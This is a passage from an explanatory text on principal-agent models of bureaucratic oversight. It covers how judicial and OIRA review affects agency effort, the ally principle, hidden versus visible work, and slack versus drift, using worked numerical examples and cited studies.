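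If an observer can measure effort directly, bunching is another sign to look for. Agents with different costs who all invest just enough to pass are probably responding to the threshold. For example, suppose two agents at 0.75 face costs of 5.4 and 4.8 per unit of capacity. Without review, they would invest 0.1 and 0.2. Under review, both invest 0.44, the minimum needed to pass.

Verdicts may still contain some information if agents are unsure which overseer they will get. *Deference Realities* (2026) uses such a model and about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875 to study whether agencies won more often in periods when the law required courts to defer more to them. In the model, the agency chooses how boldly to interpret a statute, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each judge has a limit on how much boldness they will tolerate, and the agency doesn't know which judge will hear the case.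 The agency gains more from a bolder interpretation, but only if the judge upholds it.

If the judges' limits are spread evenly over the scale, the agency does best to choose 0.5, and it wins half the time. Suppose the law then tells every judge to tolerate an extra 0.2. An agency that stayed at 0.5 would now win 70% of the time. An agency that adjusts to the new law does best to move to 0.6, where it wins 60% of the time, using some of the new leniency to be bolder and some to be safer. Because the agency adapts, its win rate shows only part of the effect of the legal change.

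The cases show no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Their success rate did not clearly improve after the courts became more deferential in the late 1930s, or after the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Agencies with a strong preference for bold decisions may have responded to the leniency by making bolder ones, offsetting most of its effect on their success rate. *Deference Realities* favours a simpler explanation, that the official standard has little influence on judges. They don't have time to examine most cases afresh, and in the few they care about, they can usually find a way around the standard. Like the overseer's announcement in the careless report example, such a doctrine doesn't bind the person who will make the decision, so an agency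 has little reason to adjust its work to it.

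## Why disagreement between agent and overseer can raise effort

So far, the aims of the agent and the overseer have been fixed. But a principal that appoints the agent can choose how much the agent will disagree with the overseer. The usual advice is the ally principle, which says that, other things being equal, a principal should give more authority to agents who share its preferences. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call this an axiom of institutional design but add that actual institutions often depart from it.

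If the agent's effort is fixed, the ally principle is hard to fault, because an ally aims for the outcome the principal wants. In Turner's 2019 model, however, the agent's effort determines how erratic the outcomes are. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004) found in *Spatial Models of Delegation* that surprisingly many results about delegation depend on treating uncertainty as fixed, so a model that lets it vary might well lead to different advice.

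### What the principal gets from each agent

The principal's ideal point is 0, so the principal loses a² + V(e) if the overseer upholds the agent's decision and F if the overseer overturns it.

Under perfect deference, every agent in the running example invests 0.1, so the principal loses a² + 3.43. This loss is smallest, at 3.43, when the agent is an ally (a = 0), so the ally principle holds. Under perfect scepticism, the principal loses F whichever agent it chooses.

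The ally principle fails under conditional deference, when the agent invests exactly at the threshold. The overseer's rule then holds with equality, so F − V(e) = a² − 2ar, and the variance of the agent's work is F − a² + 2ar. Adding a² for the agent's target gives the principal's loss, F + 2ar. Written as a payoff, this is

**−2ar − F**

With the overseer at r = −1, the principal's loss is 4 − 2a, so it falls as the agent moves further from the overseer. A more biased agent aims at a worse target for the principal, but the overseer dislikes that target even more and demands steadier work to make up for it. The target adds a² to the principal's loss, while the overseer's demand reduces the variance by a² − 2ar. The a² terms cancel, leaving the principal with a net gain of −2ar, which is 2a here.

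The table compares this arrangement with one in which the principal reviews the work itself (r = 0).

| Agent's ideal point (a) | Investment with the overseer at −1 | Principal's loss with the overseer at −1 | Principal's loss if it reviews the work itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.10 | 4.43 | 4.00 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.00 | 3.68 |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 2.50 | 3.99 |
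| 0.89 | 0.62 | 2.22 | 4.00 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

A biased agent is better for the principal than an ally only if the agent is between about 0.29 and 0.89. The best agent is at about 0.89, just short of the point where the agent gives up. An agent with only a little bias, such as one at 0.25, is worse than an ally because it aims at a slightly worse target and works no harder.

The agent and the overseer also have to be on opposite sides of the principal. Agents at −2.5 and 0.5 are equally far from the overseer, and both invest 0.24 to satisfy the overseer. But the principal loses 9 with the agent at −2.5 and 3 with the agent at 0.5. The overseer and the agent at −2.5 both want outcomes well below 0, so the overseer asks for much less investment than the principal would need to make up for such a distant target.

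Turner shows generally that when oversight raises the agent's investment, the principal benefits from an agent biased in the opposite direction from the overseer. This benefit depends on effective oversight. If nobody reviewed the work, an agent at 0.89 would invest 0.1, the same as an ally, and the principal would lose 4.22. Bias alone doesn't lead agents to invest more in this model, because they all dislike variance equally, however extreme their aims.

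The same arithmetic shows when the principal should delegate rather than keep the fallback. When the agent invests exactly at the threshold, delegating beats the fallback only if the agent and the overseer are on opposite sides of the principal. When the agent invests only what it would have invested anyway, delegating beats the fallback only if the agent is within about 0.75 of the principal, and the agent at −1 is too far away.

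### Why the principal needs someone else to review

A principal that reviews the work itself can't get these gains. At its own threshold, it is indifferent between the agent's work and the fallback, so it loses exactly F. It could announce that it will overturn anything from the agent at 0.89 with a capacity below 0.62, but the agent wouldn't believe it, because the principal would do better by upholding some of that work. If the agent invested 0.3, for example, the principal would lose 3.26 by upholding and 4 by overturning. The overseer at −1 would prefer to overturn the same work.

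An overseer with the right bias can therefore substitute for commitment. If the principal could commit to a standard, it would do best to choose an agent at about 0.76 and demand a capacity of 0.55, and it would lose about 2.19. A principal that can't commit can get the same result by appointing that agent and an overseer at about −1.19. Even a principal able to commit wouldn't choose an ally here, because an ally doesn't mind the fallback enough. An ally would invest at most 0.2 to avoid reversal, leaving the principal with a loss of 2.92.

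Disagreement between agent and overseer can raise effort only if the principal can't overrule the overseer. When the agent's work is at 0.89 and capacity is 0.3, the principal would want to reinstate what the overseer had overturned. If it could, the agent would have no reason to invest more than the principal requires. Courts are fairly safe from this problem because an agency's superiors can't normally reverse a judgment. A White House office is less safe because the President can overrule it.

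### Advisers who have to persuade

Turner's agent works harder so that it won't lose the decision. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, find a different motive for effort in an adviser who doesn't make the decision. The adviser and the decision maker both want the decision to match some unknown fact, but they start with different opinions about what that fact is likely to be. The adviser can search for evidence, but searching takes effort, and the decision maker can't see how hard the adviser searches. The adviser can hide evidence but can't fake it.

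Suppose the decision maker expects the answer to be 0 and the adviser expects 1, each with a variance of 1. If evidence turns up, both see it, and each moves halfway from its original opinion to what the evidence indicates. Without evidence, the decision will be 0, and the adviser expects a loss of 2, with 1 from uncertainty and 1 from a decision it thinks is mistaken. With evidence, the variance falls to 0.5 and the two opinions are 0.5 apart, so the adviser expects a loss of 0.75. Evidence therefore reduces this adviser's expected loss by 1.25, compared with only 0.5 for an adviser who agreed with the decision maker from the start.

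The extra 0.75 comes from the adviser's confidence that the evidence will prove it right. Che and Kartik give the example of Galileo, who had good reason to look for an argument that would persuade people who were sure the earth stood still.

If only the adviser sees the evidence, it has a second reason to search. The decision maker knows that the adviser might be hiding something unwelcome, so it treats silence as a sign that the evidence goes against the adviser's opinion. The adviser can prevent that inference only by producing evidence. But an adviser with a different opinion does hide some of what it finds, so a like-minded adviser would be best if effort were fixed. Che and Kartik prove that when effort can vary, an adviser with a slightly different opinion is better than a like-minded one, because the loss from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the gain in effort.

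A difference in aims works less well. In the example, suppose the adviser also expects 0 but wants the decision to be 1 higher than the truth. Evidence is worth only 0.5 to this adviser, because it doesn't expect the evidence to move the decision its way. When the evidence is private, such an adviser still wants to avoid suspicion. But in a numerical example of Che and Kartik's, the decision maker gains from a difference in aims only if it is large. A small difference leaves the decision maker worse off, much as the agent at 0.25 does in Turner's model.

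The two kinds of disagreement can also offset each other. An adviser who expects 1 but wants the decision to be 0.5 lower than the truth would agree with the decision maker about what to do once they had the evidence, so it would have no reason to hide any. Evidence would still be worth 0.75 to it.

A disagreeing adviser, like Turner's biased agent, does its extra work only while someone else makes the decision. Aghion and Tirole argued in 1997 that giving an agent authority encourages it to become informed, because it can then use what it learns. In their model, it makes no difference who is in charge if nobody learns anything. In Che and Kartik's model, it matters even then, because an adviser in charge can act on its own opinion. Putting the adviser who expects 1 in charge therefore reduces the value of evidence to that adviser from 1.25 to 0.5.

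### Zealots and their reviewers

Bias can also motivate an agent directly, by making it care more about the job. Bubb and Warren (2014), in *Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review*, use this effect to explain why presidents appoint agency heads with more extreme views than their own and then have a more moderate official review their rules. In their model, an agency searches for something worth regulating, such as a harmful pollutant. If it finds one, someone must decide how strict the rule will be.

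For example, suppose a rule of strictness s has benefits of s and costs of s²/2. A president who weighs benefits and costs equally wants a strictness of 1, while an agency head who weighs benefits 1.5 times as heavily as costs wants 1.5. The agency will search harder the more a rule is worth to it.

| Agency's weight on benefits | Who sets the strictness | Strictness | Worth to the agency | Worth to the president |
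|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agency | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | the agency | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | a reviewer with a weight of 1 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 1.5 | a reviewer with a weight of 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.045 | 0.495 |

A zealous agency that can set rules freely searches harder, but its rules are worth less to the president. Adding a reviewer who shares the president's views restores the value of each rule and keeps most of the extra motivation. Because the reviewer controls how strict the rules are, the president can appoint the most extreme agency head available. Review therefore makes it safer to appoint zealots in Bubb and Warren's model, whereas many political scientists had treated loyal appointees and central review as substitutes.

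The last row shows why the president's best reviewer leans slightly towards the agency. Moving the reviewer from 1 to 1.1 makes a rule worth 4.5% more to the agency and only 1% less to the president. This looks like the opposite of Turner's advice to put the overseer on the far side of the principal from the agent.

The difference arises because Bubb and Warren's reviewer sets the strictness itself, whereas Turner's overseer can only uphold or overturn the agent's decision. In a footnote, Bubb and Warren consider a reviewer that has only a veto and can see how strict the rule is. The agency then proposes the strictest rule that the reviewer will accept. To get a strictness of 1.1, the president needs a reviewer that gives benefits a weight of 0.55, because such a reviewer finds a rule of that strictness barely better than no rule. So if the reviewer has only a veto, it should be more sceptical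 of regulation than the president, as in Turner's model.

Bubb and Warren illustrate their argument with two agencies under President Nixon. In 1969, the FTC had a reputation for doing very little. Nixon's new chairman removed 18 of its 31 most senior staff in six months, and the next one replaced about a third of the middle and lower ranks, favouring people committed to consumer protection. A Republican senator told a later nominee for chairman that he hoped he would become "a real zealot in terms of consumer affairs". The FTC is independent of the President, so it had no White House reviewer to restrain it. Nixon's first EPA administrator, William Ruckelshaus, also pursued polluters aggressively, but in 1971 the White House budget office began requiring EPA to clear its rules with it first. The ozone dispute of 2011 fits this pattern, since President Obama had appointed both the environmentalist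 who ran EPA and the advocate of cost-benefit analysis who ran OIRA.

These cases are consistent with the theory but don't test it, because presidents also appoint zealots to please the groups that supported them, as Bubb and Warren acknowledge. A better test would use their prediction that presidents choose more extreme people for agencies subject to OIRA's review than for independent agencies.

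An agency that disagrees too much with its reviewer may also hide information. Suppose a reviewer with a weight of 1 thinks half of all pollutants are worth regulating at a strictness of 1 and the other half at 2. If the reviewer doesn't know which kind a pollutant is, it picks 1.5. An agency that knows the pollutant is the milder kind will say so if its own weight is below 1.25, because 1 is then closer than 1.5 to what it wants. A more zealous agency will keep quiet. When such information matters a lot, the president does better to appoint an agency head who is just moderate enough to disclose it.

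### Gatekeepers who start out opposed

The model closest in spirit to Turner's is about drug approval. In *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, Tai (2013) asks why Congress should let a regulator evaluate the evidence on new drugs even if Congress could evaluate it equally well. The company running the trials is the agent, the regulator is the overseer, and Congress is the principal.

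Suppose a drug is equally likely to be good or bad, and Congress gains 2 from approving a good drug and 3 from rejecting a bad one. With no evidence, it would reject every drug, for an average gain of 1.5. If it follows a trial that is right 60% of the time, it also gains 1.5 on average, so 60% is the lowest accuracy it would act on. A company that finds research expensive will run a trial with exactly that accuracy. Congress then gains nothing from the trial, and it can't credibly insist on a more accurate one.

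Now suppose the decision belongs to a regulator who gains 1 from approving a good drug and 4 from rejecting a bad one, and so won't act on a trial that is right less than 80% of the time. If the company still thinks the drug worth testing, it runs the better trial, and Congress's average gain rises to 2. The best regulator for Congress is the most demanding one who doesn't put the company off research altogether. The same reasoning leads to the agent at 0.89 in Turner's model. Tai compares the regulator to Rogoff's conservative central banker, whom a government appoints because the banker dislikes inflation more than the public does. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also find that an overseer more sceptical than society can be useful, in a model where the overseer can't see all of the agent's work.

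Congress again has to resist intervening. If the company presented a 70% trial and the regulator refused it, Congress would want to approve the drug. Congress can keep itself from intervening by giving up the decision for good, or it can keep the decision but hear from the company only through the regulator, so that weak evidence never reaches it. Tai finds that the second arrangement can do as well as the first whenever giving up the decision helps.

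Lobbying Congress also becomes less useful, because a company gains nothing by making Congress slightly keener on new drugs as long as the regulator's standard remains higher than Congress's.

The intermediary's opposition helps in this model because the company's evidence can be good or bad but not false. Tai contrasts this model with ones in which an informed party can say whatever it likes. In some of those models, the best intermediary's preferences lie between the leader's and the informed party's, because the informed party reveals more to a listener whose preferences are closer to its own.

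Opposed overseers can also change what an agency proposes, not just how hard it works. In *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies*, Wiseman (2009) asks why Congress tolerates OIRA, which answers to the President. In his model, an agency writes a rule without knowing whether the President will find the issue important enough to intervene. To limit a possible intervention, it moves its proposal away from its own ideal, generally towards what Congress wants. If the President doesn't intervene, Congress gets a better rule than it would without OIRA. If the President does, OIRA moves the rule towards the President's position, which may still suit Congress better than the agency's own.

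Both branches are more likely to gain if their policy preferences are fairly close and Congress's are fairly far from the agency's. In Turner's model, though, the principal's gain also grows with its distance from the overseer, until the agent gives up. Wiseman's overseer reduces drift because it can see a rule's content and rewrite it, while Turner's sees only capacity and reduces slack. OIRA's changes can be large. After it intervened in a rule to prevent dust explosions in grain elevators, the final version exempted more than 90% of working elevators from the dust controls.

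### How easily the pairing goes wrong

In Turner's model, the best agent for the principal disagrees with the overseer only slightly less than agents that give up, which leave the principal with a loss of 4. Suppose the principal's estimate of an agent's position is off by 0.1, too high or too low with equal probability, while the agent and the overseer still know each other's aims. If the principal tries to appoint an agent at 0.89, it will lose 3.21 on average, not much less than with an ally. Aiming for 0.75 reduces the average loss to 2.50. A principal that is at all unsure should therefore choose less disagreement than the formula recommends.

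The overseer may also change while the agent stays. If an overseer at 0.5 replaced the one at −1, it would uphold any decision by the agent at 0.75, and the agent would go back to investing 0.1. The principal would then lose 3.99, whereas with an ally as agent it would lose 3.43 under any overseer. This is a good argument for choosing allies where agents serve long terms and overseers change often.

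The outcome would be worse still if capacity were hidden. An overseer that couldn't see how much the agent at 0.75 had invested would expect an investment of no more than 0.1. It would still uphold an ally's decision, but it would overturn this agent's, leaving the principal with the fallback and a loss of 4.

Finding someone to take the job could also be difficult. The agent at 0.89 loses 4.79 whether it does the work or leaves the fallback in place, so it gains almost nothing from the post. Che and Kartik consider this problem for advisers, whom the decision maker might have to pay more for their extra effort. They find that an adviser with a different opinion is still the better choice if the decision maker cares more than advisers do about getting the decision right, or if the adviser expects that the decision maker would otherwise turn to someone more like-minded.

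Other theorists have reached different conclusions about the ally principle. In Anesi and Seidmann's *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (2009), the principle fails for small changes in bias when the agent's bias is intermediate. But in a model by Gailmard and Patty that Wiseman discusses, Congress has no reason to choose experts whose views differ from those of the President they advise. Wiseman doubts that this fits the real executive branch, where agencies and presidents often disagree.

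Patty and Turner (2024) take the argument from appointments to budgets in *Strange Bedfellows*. They find that a legislator who opposes an agency's direction may still support giving it more money, and that legislators with competing aims can agree on the budget they want for it. One possible reason, based on Turner's earlier model, is that a legislator at −1 who can't change what an agent at 0.5 aims for would still prefer the agent's outcomes to be less erratic, and may be willing to pay for the capacity that makes them so.

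## Work the overseer can see and work it cannot

The overseer in Turner's 2019 model sees everything the agent invests, but real overseers see only part of the work. Officials may do much of their analysis in informal discussions that a court never sees. OIRA's staff are good at checking a cost-benefit analysis when the costs and benefits are in dollars, but they may be quite bad at checking an agency's judgment about fairness or damage to an ecosystem. The 2007 model by Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson shows how an agent divides its effort when only some of it can influence the overseer's decision.

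### Inferring the hidden work

The agent first decides whether to regulate. If it does, it chooses how much visible effort, x, and hidden effort, y, to make. Both improve the rule, but with diminishing returns. The overseer sees x but not y, and it can't judge the quality of the rule directly. It then upholds or overturns the rule. Both parties want a better rule and disagree only about how much the fallback is worth. Only the agent bears the burden of this effort, and each additional unit of either kind is more burdensome than the last.

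For example, let the rule's quality be 2√x + 2√y and the cost of the effort be (x + y)². The agent's payoff is quality minus cost if the rule takes effect, and 1.5 if the fallback does.

If nobody reviews the rule, the agent adds each kind of effort until another unit would cost as much as it adds to quality. Another unit of visible effort, x, adds 1/√x and costs 2(x + y). Another unit of hidden effort, y, adds 1/√y and costs the same. The agent therefore sets both at about 0.40, which gives a quality of 2.52, a cost of 0.63 and a payoff to the agent of 1.89.

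Under review, hidden effort still can't affect the verdict, so the agent puts in only as much as it wants for the sake of a better rule. For any given x, it raises y until

1/√y = 2(x + y)

More effort on visible work makes the right side larger, so the agent stops hidden work sooner. An agent that puts 0.8 into visible work puts only 0.23 into hidden work.

The overseer knows the agent's costs and can solve the same equation. When it sees the visible effort x, it works out the hidden effort y and the quality that the two produce, and it upholds the rule if that quality is at least what the fallback is worth to it. Suppose the fallback is worth 2.76 to the overseer. Visible effort of 0.40 implies a quality of 2.52, which isn't enough. The lowest visible effort the overseer will accept is 0.8, which contributes 1.79 to quality, and the hidden effort that goes with it contributes another 0.97.

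### Unaffected, constrained or dissuaded

The agent's response depends on how much the overseer likes the fallback:

| Worth of the fallback to the overseer | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Agent's payoff | The agent is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 2.52 | 1.89 | unaffected |
| 2.60 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 2.60 | 1.87 | constrained |
| 2.76 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 2.76 | 1.69 | constrained |
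| 2.90 | 0 | 0 | no rule | 1.50 | dissuaded |

An agent is unaffected if the effort it would choose anyway satisfies the overseer, which happens here when the fallback is worth no more than 2.52 to the overseer. It is constrained if it has to show more visible effort than it would like but still prefers that to the fallback. It is dissuaded if it would have regulated without review but prefers the fallback to meeting the overseer's demand. The agent switches from constrained to dissuaded when the fallback is worth about 2.83 to the overseer. At 2.90, for example, satisfying the overseer would leave the agent with a payoff of about 1.28, so it writes no rule and gets 1.5.

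A constrained agent produces a better rule than it would without review, because its visible effort rises by more than its hidden effort falls, bringing its total effort from 0.79 to 1.03. But it puts too much of that total into visible effort (0.80) and too little into hidden effort (0.23). At that split, a little more hidden effort would improve the rule almost twice as much as the same amount of visible effort. Dividing the same total evenly would raise quality from 2.76 to 2.88, and both the agent and the overseer would prefer it.

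Sometimes the bad division of effort results in no rule at all. Suppose the fallback is worth 1.75 to the agent and still 2.76 to the overseer. Without review, the agent would regulate, since that gives it 1.89. With review, satisfying the overseer would leave the agent with only 1.69, so it makes no rule. An even split of the same effort would have given the agent 1.81 and the overseer 2.88, both more than they get from the fallback.

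The overseer and the agent can't reach an even split, with 0.52 of each kind of effort, because the agent can't commit to its hidden effort. If the overseer agreed to accept 0.52 of visible effort, the agent would put only 0.34 into the hidden work, and quality would be 2.60. The overseer expects this and refuses. Sending the rule back with instructions to do more hidden work doesn't help either, because the overseer can't check whether the agent obeyed.

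These results assume that neither kind of effort affects how productive the other is. In practice, one may partly replace the other, as when an agency can learn what a rule will cost either from a formal study or by talking to industry. Or each may make the other more valuable, as when making a rule enforceable is more useful because the rule is also efficient. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that their results still hold when either effect is moderate. But if the two kinds of effort strongly reinforce each other, an agent that has to do more visible work will also do more hidden work.

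### What an employer can do about it

The idea comes from the theory of employment. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that the tests measure and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test.

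Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution is often to offer no incentive at all. Suppose a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the builder attends to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. A bonus for punctuality would draw all of the builder's effort towards finishing on time. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the owner does best to pay a fixed sum, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and don't much care how they divide it.

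An overseer with a veto can't copy this solution. The owner can decide to ignore punctuality because he sets the terms before the work starts, but the overseer judges a finished rule. If the visible effort implies that the rule is worse than the fallback, the overseer will overturn it, regardless of how that policy affects the agent's priorities. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to put measurable and unmeasurable tasks in separate jobs, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second. A court can't reorganize an agency this way, although the agency's head might be able to.

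### Suspicion that confirms itself

Once some effort is hidden, the overseer's beliefs about it matter, and several beliefs can be consistent with everyone's behaviour. Suppose the overseer at 2.76 assumes that an agent showing less than 0.9 of visible effort has done no hidden work. It would then overturn a rule with 0.85 of visible effort. An agent that expected to be overturned would do no hidden work, so the assumption would be correct. To avoid being overturned, the agent would put in 0.9 of visible effort, giving a quality of 2.80 and a payoff of 1.58, still above its fallback of 1.5.

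Such an overseer gets a better rule than its fallback even though it cannot commit, because its suspicion takes the place of a binding promise.

Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson rule this out by restricting what the overseer may believe. Visible effort burdens the agent, so no agent would put 0.85 into a rule it expected to be overturned. An overseer that sees 0.85 should therefore conclude that the agent expected the rule to be upheld. An agent with that expectation also does its hidden work. Under this restriction the model has only one equilibrium, and whenever the overseer constrains the agent, the overseer gets no more than the value of its fallback.

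The difficulty is common to games in which one party infers hidden choices from visible ones. *Signaling Private Choices* (In and Wright, 2018) notes that such games normally have many equilibria and proposes a general rule for choosing the reasonable ones. The rule is sensible if the agent thinks as carefully as the model assumes. It is less compelling for a real court that firmly distrusts an agency, because the agency will avoid testing that distrust and the court will have few chances to learn that it was wrong.

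### Longer statements and missing projects

US environmental reviews seem to contain too much visible work. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and opponents of a project can sue if they think the study left something out. The regulations said that a final environmental impact statement should normally be shorter than 150 pages, or 300 for an unusually large or complex project. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group, cites a White House council's survey of 656 statements from 2013 to 2018, in which the average final statement was 661 pages long and only 7% met the 150-page limit. The foundation attributes the length to agencies' attempts to make their statements "litigation-proof".

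The Supreme Court gave a similar account in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. According to SCOTUSblog, Justice Kavanaugh wrote that because courts had not been deferential enough, agencies that feared litigation had spent ever more time on ever longer statements. He also described something like dissuasion, complaining in a passage quoted by the law firm Holland & Hart that "fewer projects make it to the starting line".

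This fits the model but supports only half of its prediction. Long statements show that agencies do a lot of work that judges can see, but not that they neglect work that judges can't see, which would be hard to find out. The Court was also justifying a ruling that made review more lenient, so its account isn't neutral. The ruling may provide a better test. If lower courts become more deferential, the model implies that statements will get shorter and agencies will do more of the unseen work, but also that the agencies' decisions will get worse, because total effort will fall.

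Acs and Cameron (2013), in *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect*, looked for dissuasion at OIRA more systematically by counting the rules that 25 agencies began between 1995 and 2010. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA reviewed the rules of liberal agencies such as EPA especially heavily. If heavy review dissuades agencies, those agencies should have started fewer major rules (those costing more than $100 million).

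A president who directs OIRA also appoints the heads of the agencies, and an appointee hostile to regulation could cut the number of rules even without OIRA's review. To separate the two effects, Acs and Cameron included seven independent commissions, to which presidents make appointments but whose rules OIRA doesn't review. They found no evidence that review reduced the number of major rules. Agencies did start fewer of the smaller rules under Bush, but so did the independent commissions, which suggests that the appointees were the cause.

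Orders from Congress alone don't seem to explain why agencies kept writing major rules. Over a third of the major rules had a legal deadline, but excluding those made no material difference to the results.

This is some, but not strong, evidence against widespread dissuasion. The estimated effect of heavy review on major rules was negative but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The counts also can't show whether review constrained the agencies that carried on. As Acs and Cameron point out, an agency that worked harder because of OIRA and cut a rule's cost from $500 million to $300 million would still have produced one major rule.

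### Why the agent gains from disclosure

In Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, making the hidden effort visible sometimes helps the agent and never hurts it, although one might expect agents to like hidden work because they can slack off on it.

In the constrained agent's case, the fallback is worth 2.76 to the overseer. If the overseer could see both kinds of effort, the agent could reach a quality of 2.76 with the least effort, about 0.47 of each kind. Its total effort would fall from 1.03 to 0.95 and its payoff would rise from 1.69 to 1.85. It would be willing to give up as much as about 0.17 of that payoff to make its hidden work visible. The dissuaded agent, whose fallback is worth 1.75, would also gain, because it could satisfy the overseer and still have 1.85.

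The overseer gains nothing in either case, because the rule it now accepts is worth 2.76, the same as the rule it accepted before or the fallback it had. It would like to use its better view of the work to insist on more, but the agent knows that the overseer will uphold anything at least as good as the fallback.

The agent can safely be open about its work because the overseer cannot commit. An overseer that could commit would take the whole gain from that openness. If the agent's fallback is worth 1.5, such an overseer could demand a quality of about 3.26 when all effort is visible, but only about 2.83 when some is hidden. The agent would end up with 1.5 either way, so it would have no reason to go to any trouble to disclose its work.

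Concealment also doesn't deceive the overseer in this model. The overseer can't see the hidden effort but estimates it correctly, so the agent never gets credit for work it hasn't done. This depends on the overseer knowing how hard the agent finds the work. If some agents found hidden work unusually hard and the overseer couldn't tell which, those agents might well prefer to pass for ordinary ones.

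Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson recommend making disclosure easier and overseers more expert, and they mention that OIRA had recently hired more staff with scientific training. Earlier work, including a 1992 paper by Banks and Weingast, treated agencies as having a motive to hide information, which suggests forcing them to disclose it. But compulsion achieves little if agencies already want to disclose. Their work then stays hidden because it is unobservable in principle or because showing it would take more effort than it would save. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson also suggest that several overseers with different expertise might see more of the work, though each additional layer of review has its own drawbacks.

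The agent's gain depends on the overseer staying the same. Suppose that, once everything is visible, someone replaces the overseer with one who values the fallback at 3.26. The new overseer would credibly demand a quality of 3.26, just as the overseer with the power to commit did, and the agent would be back at 1.5. An agent that foresees this replacement has less reason to volunteer information.

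### When slack is the problem

Whether any of this is good for the principal, here society as a whole, depends partly on whether society values the fallback as the agent does or as the overseer does. If society agrees with the overseer, the agent's enthusiasm for regulating is drift. It also depends on how officials would otherwise have spent their time. If they would have spent it at leisure, society loses nothing from their effort, and their reluctance to work is slack. If they would have spent it on other useful rules, society loses that work.

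Suppose first that slack is the only problem. Society then values the fallback at 1.5, as the agent does, but doesn't count the cost of effort. Without review, society gets a rule worth 2.52. An overseer that shared society's view of the fallback would uphold that rule, so review would make no difference.

Society does better with a more sceptical overseer, up to the point where the overseer dissuades the agent. When the overseer constrains the agent, the quality of the rule equals the value the overseer places on the fallback, so any increase in that value improves the rule by the same amount. The best overseer for society therefore values the fallback at about 2.83, almost twice as highly as society does.

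As in Turner's 2019 model, going slightly too far causes a large loss. An overseer at 2.84 dissuades the agent, and society's payoff drops from 2.83 to the fallback's 1.5.

*Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about moderation with a related model. Two rivals on opposite sides of the political spectrum can each spend effort on developing a good proposal. A centrist chooses between the proposals, and veto players on either side can block the choice. Everyone can see how good each proposal is, so the model has no hidden work. If the veto players are somewhat extreme, the rival who dislikes the status quo may write a moderate, high-quality proposal to get past the opposing veto player, and the centrist may benefit. If they are very extreme, neither rival develops a proposal.

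Mild vetoes have different effects in the two models. An overseer who is only a little sceptical changes nothing when there is a single agent, but when there are two rivals, even moderate veto players harm the centrist, because protecting the status quo weakens the competition that made both rivals work. Hirsch and Shotts apply the two-rival model to the US Senate, where most bills need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. They argue that as senators grew more polarized after the 1970s, this requirement went from encouraging good proposals to producing gridlock. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's single-agent model fits most agency rules better, since an agency rarely has a competitor writing a rival rule.

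### When drift is the problem

Now suppose that society values the fallback at 2.76, as the overseer does, and bears the full cost of the agent's effort. Review makes society worse off, although it looks more appropriate here because the overseer and society agree about when a rule is worth having. The constrained agent produces a rule worth 2.76, the same as the fallback, and subtracting the effort cost of 1.07 leaves society with 1.69.

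Abolishing review would be better than that. An unreviewed agent chooses its effort to maximize quality minus cost, which is also what society now cares about, so society gets 1.89. Banning the agent from regulating would be better still, since society would keep the fallback, worth 2.76. The overseer doesn't see the problem because it doesn't bear the cost of the effort.

The table gives society's payoff when the fallback is worth 1.5 to the agent and 2.76 to the overseer, and adds a society whose view lies between theirs:

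| Worth of the fallback to society | Does society bear the cost of effort? | No review | Review | Ban on regulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 (slack only) | no | 2.52 | 2.76 | 1.50 |
| 1.80 | no | 2.52 | 2.76 | 1.80 |
| 1.80 | yes | 1.89 | 1.69 | 1.80 |
| 2.76 (drift only) | yes | 1.89 | 1.69 | 2.76 |

Review ranks first in both rows where the agent's effort is no loss to society, and last in both rows where it is. So whether the effort is a loss to society matters more here than whose side society takes. The complaint about 661-page environmental statements, for example, depends on the effort being such a loss, and would be much weaker if the officials would otherwise have been idle.

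Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson show that when drift is the only problem, review never does better than both a ban and no review. If review constrains the agent, a ban is better. If it dissuades the agent, it has the same effect as a ban. If it leaves the agent unaffected, the result is the same as with no review.

This comparison takes one rule at a time, but a society usually has to choose its institutions before it knows which rules will come up. Suppose the fallback is worth 1 to society and the overseer for half of all proposed rules and 3 for the other half, while the agent always values it at 1. Without review, the agent regulates every time and society gets 1.89. Under a general ban, society gets 2 on average. With review, the agent is free to write the first kind of rule and gives up on the second, and society gets about 2.44. An overseer that shares society's view of the fallback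 can therefore help against drift by screening out the second kind of rule, even though society would lose on any rule where the overseer made the agent work harder.

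## Reviewing the procedure or reviewing the decision

In the earlier models of effort under a veto, the overseer could see some or all of the agent's work but couldn't judge the resulting decision. Turner (2022), in *Reviewing Procedure versus Judging Substance*, compared procedural review, where the overseer examines only the agent's effort, with substantive review, where it also examines the decision. Turner found that the overseer can end up worse off under substantive review, even though judging both would seem to give it more control.

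### Three kinds of chemical

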